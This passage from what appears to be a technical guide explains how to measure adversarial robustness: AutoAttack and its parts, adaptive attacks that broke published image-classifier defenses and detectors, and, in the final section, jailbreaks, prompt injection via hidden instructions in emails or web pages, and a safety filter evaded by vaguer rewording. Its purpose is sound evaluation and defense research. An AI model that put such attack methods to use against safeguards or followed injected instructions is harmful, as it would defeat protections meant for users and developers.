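APGD sets its step size automatically, which removes the setting that spoiled several of the PGD tests described earlier. Croce and Hein's design starts with steps of size 2ε to explore the allowed region, then uses smaller ones to refine the result. At preset checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not cut at the last checkpoint. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. With ε = 8/255, the steps can shrink from 16/255 to 8/255, 4/255 and so on.

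The DLR loss addresses the numerical failures of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form it is

−(correct label's score − highest wrong score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 5 for the correct label and 3 and 1 for the next two, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the loss at −0.5, so a model can't stop the attack just by scaling up its scores. The loss becomes positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest score, which cross-entropy does not guarantee.

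When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they retested more than 50 models from recently published papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 points. At the time, authors chose and tuned their own attacks. Since then, many authors have tested with AutoAttack before publication, so a similar retest now would lower the reported accuracies by less.

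*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs the four parts separately on a strong CIFAR-10 model. The table gives the average total of forward and backward passes per image.

| Attack | Passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 756 | 70.36% |
| APGD, DLR | 1,291 | 67.78% |
| FAB | 1,938 | 68.26% |
| Square Attack | 3,873 | 74.05% |
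| All four in order | 6,666 | 67.73% |

Accuracy under the combined attacks was only 0.05 points lower than under the best single attack, a difference of five images out of 10,000. On a second model the difference was 0.04 points. Running only the cross-entropy version would have overstated accuracy by 2.6 points.

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks and takes by far the most computation. It adds almost nothing on a model with useful gradients, but it can catch models whose gradients mislead the other three attacks, as it did with the XGBoost phishing detector that Rajhans and Khawarev tested. Dropping it saves most of the forward passes but removes that check.

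RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ε, and also records any lower accuracy found with another attack. Of the 30 CIFAR-10 models that Pan and colleagues list, nine had a lower accuracy recorded, at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. Testing the two highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models took about 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 GPU.

### Comparing attacks under equal query limits

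A tester who wants to add to AutoAttack, or replace it with something that needs less computation, has to know which attacks are strong. Papers that introduce attacks are an unreliable guide, because each tends to use its own models, settings and amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 queries per image. It tested 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors, on five CIFAR-10 models and up to four ImageNet models.

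To enforce the limit without changing an attack's code, they wrapped each model in a program that counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but can't improve. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example the attack finds, which removes the "silent success" error.

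They score each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together. For one model, the score is

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) ÷ (ρ · ε₀ − A\*).

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, A is the area under the attack's robustness curve, and A\* is the area under the curve built from the smallest change any attack found for each image. Both areas stop at ε₀, where the second curve reaches zero.

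Suppose a model classifies five unaltered images correctly, and the smallest changes found by any attack are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Then ε₀ is 10 and A\*, the average distance, is 6. An attack that finds changes of 3, 5, 8, 8 and 11 has an area of 6.8, because the 11 counts as 10. Its optimality is (10 − 6.8) ÷ (10 − 6), or 80%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an optimality of zero. An attack's final score is its average optimality over the models.

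Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of APGD scored 97.6%, the best implementation of ordinary PGD scored 93.2%, and the worst implementation of FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack scored 100% under any norm, so even the strongest missed smaller changes that some other attack found. The score has the same weakness as the defense rankings based on area, because a change that every attack in the pool missed doesn't lower any attack's score.

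Different implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. The table shows three cases for APGD.

| Test | Better implementation | Worse implementation | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | original, 90.9% | ART library, 26% | ART starts from five random points instead of one |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib library, 95.9% | original, 36.2% | AdvLib uses DLR, the original cross-entropy |
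| ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib library, 97.0% | original, 39.1% | AdvLib uses DLR, the original cross-entropy |

In the first case, the extra restarts used up the 2,000 queries before the search reached the smaller values of ε. With a larger limit they might have helped. In the other two cases, Cinà and colleagues suggest the different loss as the cause but did not test it separately. The inventors' code did better in one case and much worse in the other two, so a tester can't judge code by who wrote it. It is safer to run the attack first on a model with a known result.

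Several other implementations didn't run properly. For example, the DeepFool attack in the TorchAttacks library crashed when a label equalled the number of classes. A crash is easier to notice than a bad default, because a bad default still produces a plausible robust accuracy.

### What AutoAttack still misses

Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack at AutoAttack's usual limits. The results below are for the 13 models they had not used to choose the combinations, at 12,000 queries.

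| Norm | Average change in robust accuracy | As strong as AutoAttack or stronger | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 models | I3, from 20.3% to 15.5% |
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 | I3, from 34.5% to 32.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 | C10, from 57.6% to 57.4% |

Under ℓ2, the new combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on the eight CIFAR-10 models and 2.9 points on the five ImageNet models. Three of the ImageNet models, I3, I9 and I10, each lost about four or five points. For I3, almost a quarter of the images that AutoAttack had counted as robust were vulnerable to the new combination.

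Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of attacks, and running AutoAttack's own attacks for longer might not have closed it. AutoAttack used an average of only 2,204 queries per image on I3, but that average includes the images it fooled quickly and then left alone. If each of those took about 192 queries, as on a model with no robust accuracy, AutoAttack must have used roughly 10,000 on each image it failed to fool, close to the 12,000 of the new combination. The version of the combination with the fewest queries, 4,000, also reached 16.8%.

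Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by at most 0.9 points (on the ImageNet model I6). Scionis and colleagues had tuned their combinations for the whole robustness curve, which puts the combinations at a disadvantage at a single ε. They also suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are close to their limit because researchers have worked on them the most. A tester with both sets of results should combine them image by image, which can only lower the measured robust accuracy.

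Pan and colleagues tested 105 RobustBench models under ℓ∞ with a constraint-relaxation attack, which lets the perturbation exceed its limit during the search. The attack takes 150 steps toward each target label and halves the step size every 30 steps. With ε = 8/255, the first 30 steps have size 4/255 and go as follows.

1. For ten steps, the image may move up to 12/255 from the original.
2. For the next ten, the limit is 8/255 again.
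3. For one step the limit drops to 4/255, which pulls the image back toward the original.
4. For the remaining nine, the limit is 8/255.

The next 30 steps repeat the pattern with a step size of 2/255, so the limit rises to only 10/255. After every step, the program clips the perturbation in a copy of the image to 8/255 and checks whether that copy fools the model, so all the reported adversarial examples are within ε.

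The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 models, but usually by very little. On the 30 CIFAR-10 models in the published table, the average difference was 0.14 points and the largest was 0.71. However, the attack used about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes.

To check whether AutoAttack had missed some images by chance, Pan and colleagues took 18 images on which only their own attack had succeeded and ran AutoAttack on them with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on ten of the images, so repeating AutoAttack on those ten was no substitute for running a different attack.

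Most of the saving doesn't depend on relaxing the limit. Without relaxation, the same attack is a short targeted search with a margin loss. On the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models, it gave robust accuracies of 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61%, all within 0.04 points of AutoAttack's 73.71%, 72.08% and 71.59%. But this attack depends entirely on gradients, so it has no equivalent of Square Attack's check for gradient masking.

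Liu and colleagues designed their SDM attack around the fact that a high loss does not always mean the model misclassifies the input. The attack first lowers the correct label's probability, then lowers those of the second, third, fourth and fifth most likely labels in turn, so that more probability goes to the most likely wrong label. A 500-step run goes through this sequence four times.

On four defenses for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 network, SDM's success rate was on average 5.0 points higher than PGD's and 4.2 points higher than APGD's. C&W was the strongest of the older attacks on three of the four defenses. SDM's lead falls to about 1.6 points when it is compared with the best older attack for each defense. Even this comparison overstates SDM's advantage, because a tester would normally combine the older attacks. On the basic adversarially trained network, PGD and C&W together reached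 58.12%, and SDM reached 58.79%. SDM's main advantage there is that it needed 500 steps, while the two older attacks together needed 1,000.

SDM's lead depends on which attack it is compared with. In *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), an earlier version of the work, SDM led C&W by an average of 3.77 points but the stronger of two APGD variants by only 1.57. The 2026 paper describes SDM as comparable to the whole of AutoAttack and stronger when combined with it. It also claims that SDM has the highest success rate at every ε, but in its own CIFAR-10 results, APGD was slightly ahead from 16/255 upward, with 92.93% compared with 92.63% at 16/255.

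### Extra effort in black-box attacks

More computation helps less when the attacker has poor information about the target. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against an ordinary ImageNet model and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. Nine of the attacks built their adversarial examples on a substitute model. Running these nine for five times as many iterations raised their success rates on the adversarially trained model by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, with the largest gain from 15.6% to 18.7%. Extra iterations fit the image more closely to the substitute, which beyond a certain point does little to help fool the target.

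Two other attacks, BASES and TREMBA, combine substitutes with queries to the target. Doubling the queries raised BASES's success rate from 13.8% to 14.1% and TREMBA's from 32.7% to 37.8%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of more queries negligible, which fits BASES but not TREMBA. All these rates are several times higher than the paper's rates for the same attacks at ε = 4/255, so they probably come from a larger ε. Djilani and colleagues also report that more iterations and queries left the overall pattern unchanged on stronger defenses from RobustBench.

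A better substitute made far more difference. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust ImageNet models, BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary substitutes and on 12.55% once Djilani and colleagues added robust ones. The success rate of another attack, GHOST, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. A tester who had only increased the iterations would have concluded that Swin-L was almost immune to these attacks.

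Even the better black-box attacks succeeded far less often than white-box ones. At 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, while Square Attack, the strongest black-box attack, succeeded on 16.1%.

### When the extra effort changes the answer

On an adversarially trained image classifier with useful gradients, AutoAttack usually does nearly as well as any known ℓ∞ attack at the customary ε. Two independent attempts to improve on it, using different attacks and very different amounts of computation, changed average robust accuracy by 0.2 points or less. Using ten times as much computation on such a model is rarely worthwhile.

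Close comparisons are the exception. In Pan and colleagues' table, two of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies of 68.06% and 67.73% under AutoAttack. The paper's own attack lowers these to 67.35% and 67.55%, which reverses the models' order. When two models are less than about a percentage point apart, the tester should add at least one attack with a different objective before ranking them.

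The additional attack is worth running even for a single model under ℓ2 on ImageNet, where AutoAttack overstated the robustness of some models by four or five points. It is also worth running for any test that has used only cross-entropy PGD, and the DLR version of APGD is a good first addition because it takes little compute. In both cases, once the loss has stopped rising, a new kind of attack is a better use of queries than more steps of the old one.

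All these figures come from defenses that leave the model's gradients mostly intact. Some defenses are designed to defeat all four of AutoAttack's parts, and the standard test can be wrong about them by tens of percentage points, no matter how long it runs.

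## Designing an attack for a particular defense

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so a developer can build a defense that stops those four and little else. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the tester designs it for a particular defense. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack constructed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back until they have finished a model.

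### Why a strong ready-made attack is not enough

Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on even the strongest existing attacks at their default settings, because researchers developed and tuned them against older defenses. A new defense may break an assumption that all the older ones satisfied. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put this as an informal theorem: for any attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defense that stops it.

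One example defense rounds an undefended network's output scores very finely. This hardly changes the predictions but leaves no usable gradient. An attacker who has read the code can remove the rounding to recover the gradient.

An adaptive attack designed for one defense is only a ready-made attack when reused on another. In 2017, almost no papers proposing defenses included an adaptive attack. About a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues found that authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to their own.

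### From reading the code to a working attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and recorded how they arrived at each attack, including the attempts that failed. Their procedure goes roughly as follows.

1. Read the paper and the code, and find the part that carries the defense.
2. State how that part might fail, or why the original attack might have missed adversarial examples.
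3. Choose a simple loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
4. Maximize it with a standard method such as PGD, and check that the search has converged.
5. If the attack fails, find out why, change it and test again.

A complicated defense can be easy to attack once the attacker finds the part that matters most. One of the 13 defenses, a generative classifier, uses three networks, random sampling and four scoring terms for every label. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between labels. An ordinary PGD attack on that term alone reduced accuracy below 5%.

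The original paper's results often contain clues for step 2. For example, a defense called Mixup Inference blends each image with others before classifying it. Its reported accuracy was nearly the same under the paper's adaptive attack as under an attack that ignored the defense. Knowing about the defense should have helped the attacker, so the adaptive attack was probably poor. Its code generated several adversarial examples with a weak attack and averaged them. Running PGD through the whole blending step worked better.

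Simplicity matters because it makes failures easier to diagnose. An attack with one loss term can fail for few reasons, but if it has four, the tester has to work out whether one term is wrong, two conflict, or their weights are badly chosen.

### What happened to the 13 defenses

All 13 defenses were weaker than their developers had reported. The table covers the eight whose results are easiest to compare, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 except where noted.

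| Defense | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problem with the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | followed gradients that hold only very close to the image |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | used cross-entropy on very unusual scores |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | ran into numerical errors |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | stopped after ten steps |
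| EMPIR, a vote of low-precision networks | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% | not designed for the vote |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | averaged finished examples, not gradients |
| ME-Net, which drops and reconstructs pixels | 35% | 15% | did not average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | used a loss that could rise without success |

Two of the other defenses offered almost no protection. One compressed images to resist changes to a few pixels. Its developers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed, but the new attack had to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model. The other checked speech recordings by comparing the transcript of the first part with the transcript of the whole. Fooling both the recognizer and this check took a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without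 the check. The remaining three defenses were the generative classifier and two detectors.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. But the team reported results for every defense it selected, and the developers of 12 of them confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the techniques may still improve robustness in another form. For example, ME-Net's classifier kept 10% accuracy even without its pixel reconstruction, which is unusual for a network trained without adversarial examples.

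Some of the defenses made adversarial training worse. The accuracy of the network that combined ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same architecture. As with thermometer encoding, the attack that generated the training examples was probably too weak.

### Two attacks step by step

The error-correcting defense uses a group of networks that each make a different yes-or-no prediction about the image's label. Each label has its own pattern of predictions, and the defense chooses the label whose pattern is closest to the networks' output. In principle, an attacker has to change several predictions at once.

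The developers reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. True accuracy at ε = 0.5 is at most 10%, because an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The developers had interpreted the curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell as ε grew. Tramèr and colleagues took it as evidence of gradient masking and looked for the cause in the code.

The code passed each network's score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. When the scores are large, these steps cause the rounding failure described earlier, and the computed slope becomes zero.

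The new attack removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. This reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, repeated every run from five random starts, and kept any adversarial example found at any step. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to attack. It has an ordinary classifier and one detector for each label, each trained on adversarial examples. The classifier predicts a label, and the defense rejects the image if that label's detector gives a low score. Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers had done everything right and expected the defense to hold.

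The developers' attack used a flawed loss. After fooling the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels, but the defense checks the detector for the predicted label. Suppose the image shows a cat, the classifier labels it "truck", and the defense rejects scores below 0. The truck detector gives −1 and the dog detector gives 2. The attack can increase its loss from 2 to 5 by raising the dog detector's score, but the defense still rejects the image because the truck detector's score hasn't changed.

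Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target label t for the whole run. Their attack increases the classifier's score for t until that score leads all others by a small margin, then increases the score of t's detector. They ran it for 100 steps toward each wrong label and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defense, which predicts the label whose detector gives the highest score, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

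Some defenses need much less analysis. To break the ensemble-diversity defense, Tramèr and colleagues mostly improved the settings of the developers' own PGD attack.

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Add the Brendel & Bethge attack | 5% |
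| Repeat it on the remaining images | 0% |

As the later retests by Pintor and colleagues showed, AutoAttack's PGD would have been enough here.

Attacking the k-winners-take-all defense took far more computation. The defense sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many activations on or off and make the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, for a total of two million gradients per image. The usual limits on queries would have ruled out this attack, but as Athalye and colleagues point out, a model isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer.

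### A case where AutoAttack missed most of the vulnerability

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" is a more recent defense that looked convincing under AutoAttack. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and takes predictions from several layers of one network. It then combines these predictions with a function called CrossMax. The developers reported high robustness without any adversarial training. They also showed that when an attack aimed at a label such as "cat" could change a blank image without limit, it drew cat-like features. Many robust models have this property, which suggested that the defense's gradients were useful.

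Before designing their attack, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image. It was full of sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they turned off the defense's randomness.

The second check tested the developers' original attack on a model with known weaknesses, made by replacing the network's final layer and retraining it so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should succeed on every input, but this one succeeded on only 60%.

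CrossMax explains much of the difficulty. It works in three stages:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the others, so that the top label gets 0.
2. For each label, subtract its highest result across the layers.
3. For each label, sort the results and return the third highest.

Each label's final score therefore depends on at most four of the original scores, two from each of two layers. A small change to the image can alter which scores these are, but the gradient carries no information about the others.

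Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that model, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. They then averaged the gradient over many random draws, which is the usual way to handle randomness. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
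| The same, without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more draws, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack assumes it can follow the deployed model's gradient or small improvements in the model's scores. The defense's randomness and its use of CrossMax violated this assumption. Removing CrossMax from the attack made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10.

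These figures come from 100 images, so chance alone could move a result near 11% by about three points in either direction. That variation is small compared with the 51-point gap between AutoAttack and the final result.

The first version of the retest also had a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the program measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be many times larger than ε. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples to disk and checked them with a separate program that contained only the original defense and data. This check is more important for an adaptive attack than for a standard one, because the tester has usually just written the code and may have changed the model to get a gradient.

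### Defenses with dummy labels

Some defenses leave the gradient intact but change which outputs count as errors. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses that give every real label a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs instead of 10. The model is trained to label an unaltered cat image "cat" and an adversarially altered one "dummy cat". In use, the program converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

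AutoAttack treats the model as wrong whenever the correct label no longer has the highest score. Suppose an attack changes the scores of a cat image as follows.

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 1 |
| Dummy cat | 2 | 4 |
| Dog | 0 | 3 |

The score for "cat" has dropped below the others, so the attack has succeeded by AutoAttack's criterion. But the highest output is now "dummy cat", so the defense still classifies the input as "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to make some other output exceed both "cat" and "dummy cat".

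DAWA therefore lowers both scores at once. Its loss is

α · (cross-entropy for the real label) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy for its dummy),

where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·d)), d is the real label's score minus the dummy's, and c is a constant. If the two scores are equal, each term gets half the weight. With c = 2, which is close to the best value in one of the tests, a lead of 1 for the real label raises its weight to 0.88. As the attack lowers one score, the weight shifts toward the other. Giving all the weight to the higher score worked less well than this gradual shift.

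The rest is a gradient-sign attack with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table's last column adds runs targeting particular wrong labels, for a total of 1,000 steps.

| Base training method | Data | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-10 | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
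| PGD training | CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-100 | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first model, DAWA did more damage in three steps than AutoAttack did in about 4,900. Running AutoAttack for longer would have been a poor way to find these failures because it was searching for the wrong thing. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for this defense, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA attack, but the gap is about the same.

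The first model's 29.52% is also well below the 44.3% for basic PGD training in the benchmark results that Pan cites. The dummy labels allowed higher accuracy on unaltered images (88.81%), but they also reduced robustness, which AutoAttack did not detect.

### How a detector changes the objective

When a defense includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. The tester also has to report how many unaltered images the detector rejects, because a detector could block every attack by rejecting every image.

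Standard attacks often produce images that are easy to detect. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so the model becomes unusually confident in the wrong label. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the original label. *The Odds are Odd*, one of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues broke, checks for both signs by adding noise to the image and measuring how the scores shift. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

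To make their altered images look ordinary to the model, Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to bring the attacked image's scores as close as possible to those of the unaltered image. If the scores match, any check based on them should give the same result for both images. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Averaging had helped little when the developers added it to ordinary PGD, because their attack still produced overconfident predictions.

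*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* rejects an image if noise changes its prediction too much, or if PGD needs too many steps to change its label. The defense's developers tried to get past both checks with a four-term loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it back along the straight line toward the original image. A binary search along that line usually found a point that resisted noise but was close enough to the decision boundary for PGD to change its label in few steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, with no attacks detected.

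The developers' PGD had also left out the sign of the gradient, so it barely changed images that the model classified confidently. At ε = 0.1 it succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss, a gap that led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code. The detector used the same version of PGD to count steps, so its measure of distance to the boundary was unreliable too.

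Later detectors are also trained on adaptive attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. An attacker therefore has to make both networks favor the same wrong label.

They tested the verifier with attacks designed for both goals and attacked four older detectors using each detector's own score. They set all the detectors to reject about 5% of unaltered images. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

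| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Classifier confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, computed from all the scores | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from normal features | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation patterns | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The older detectors did worse than random guessing. On CIFAR-10, the energy detector had an AUROC of about 0.02, meaning it scored an attacked image as more suspicious than an unaltered one only about 2% of the time.

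The new verifier is better, but more than half of the successful attacks still got past it. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adaptive training, 99.8% got past. The activation patterns that give "signature-guided" training its name improved the verifier's accuracy on unaltered images but didn't improve detection. Without them, only 51.1% of the successful attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10.

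Even 57% may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Each attack aimed at one preselected wrong label, and an attacker who could try all nine and keep the best result would probably do better. Two other ℓ∞ attacks gave nearly the same result as PGD, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that the verifier detects properties the attacks share. But all three were gradient attacks with similar goals, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different method would also fail. Under an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, a different attack got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 37.6% on STL-10.

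### Objections to adaptive testing

No fixed procedure for adaptive testing guarantees a good attack. Even the rule about choosing a suitable loss has exceptions. EMPIR predicts by majority vote, so an attacker needs to fool only two of its three networks. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the average of all three. They knew this loss did not match the goal, but it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. They offer their methods as examples and advise against copying them as templates.

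The result also depends on the attacker's skill. ME-Net's developers designed two adaptive attacks, and both did worse than the standard attack. Developers who have spent months building a defense may also be reluctant to break it. Carlini and colleagues advise them to change their mindset and try as hard as they can to prove the defense ineffective.

Some evidence suggests that skilled attackers reach similar results. Two teams tested "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" at about the same time, one with PGD and the other with APGD. Their final figures were 11.3% and 13.8% on CIFAR-10, and 13.8% and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Both teams replaced CrossMax with an average, so they identified the same weak point. However, this is a single case, and both teams included researchers with long experience of breaking defenses.

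A more serious problem is that results from custom attacks are hard to compare. If one defense keeps 30% accuracy under one custom attack and another keeps 35% under a different one, the difference may come from the attacks. A common test such as AutoAttack avoids this problem, but only among defenses that satisfy its assumptions. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the 13 defenses, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while the adaptive attack succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors. Testers can run both kinds of attack and combine the results image by image. The standard result shows how the defense compares with others under the same attack, and the adaptive result gives a tighter upper bound on its robustness.

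An adaptive test also has no natural end, because after any failed attack, another idea might still work. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking asymmetrical adversarial training at 11% accuracy, partly because the defense was simple and showed no sign of masking. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts had lowered its accuracy by only one more point.

### Can the work be automated?

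In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could comprehensively evaluate a defense. Parts of the work are easy to automate, such as adding steps and restarts or checking an attack on a model with known weaknesses. It is harder to automate noticing that an output called "dummy cat" still counts as "cat". DAWA can attack other models with dummy labels automatically, but only because Yu and colleagues had already worked out how the defense used those labels.

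Language-model agents can read papers and code, so they might also be able to design attacks for particular defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which an agent must break defenses by producing adversarial examples. Their agent broke 75% of the defenses written as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty is getting unfamiliar research code to work, not just knowing the attack methods. These results are from early 2025 and probably understate what newer agents can do.

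Agents earned full marks in Eniolade's clinical audit by following written instructions. They did not have to work out how a defense might fail, so their marks don't show whether agents can design an attack for a particular defense.

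## Testing language models

Because a language model writes text, an attacker tries to make it do something its developer or user has ruled out, rather than choose a wrong label. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them while working for the user.

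Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves. A weak attack makes this rate too low, just as it makes robust accuracy too high.

Tests of language models can also overstate vulnerability, because the method for deciding whether an attack succeeded can be wrong. Early tests searched replies for stock refusal phrases. Later ones mostly use another language model as a judge. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point to evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. A judge that mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones inflates the success rate. An attack optimized against a judge can even end up fooling the judge instead of the model. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in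 *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked their successful attacks by hand. Without such a check, a measured success rate isn't a reliable lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

### What takes the place of ε

No simple norm measures how much rewording a text changes its meaning, so testers have to limit the attacker in other ways. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) lists six choices that a threat model for language models should specify.

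| Choice | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's standing instructions | written to stop this attack | none |
| Control of the input | attacker adds text to a fixed request | attacker writes everything |
| Type of input | text only | images or audio too |
| Goal | one exact reply | any unwanted reply |
| Length | a set number of changes | unlimited |
| Point of attack | the text | the numbers that stand for the text inside the model |

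Schwinn and colleagues recommend keeping the limits loose, because a defense that works only under tight limits may fail when one of them changes. Their example is a 2023 filter with a mathematical guarantee. The filter examines every stretch of the input separately, so adding text around a harmful request can't conceal it. But the guarantee holds only if the request itself still looks harmful. When they replaced the request with a vaguer one, the filter accepted it and the model began to comply. They give only one example of this, which shows that the guarantee depends on that condition but not how often the filter fails.

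### Why gradients help less with text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers representing it. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each embedding has 3,584 numbers. A tester can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to these numbers, just as they can with respect to the pixels of an image given to a classifier.

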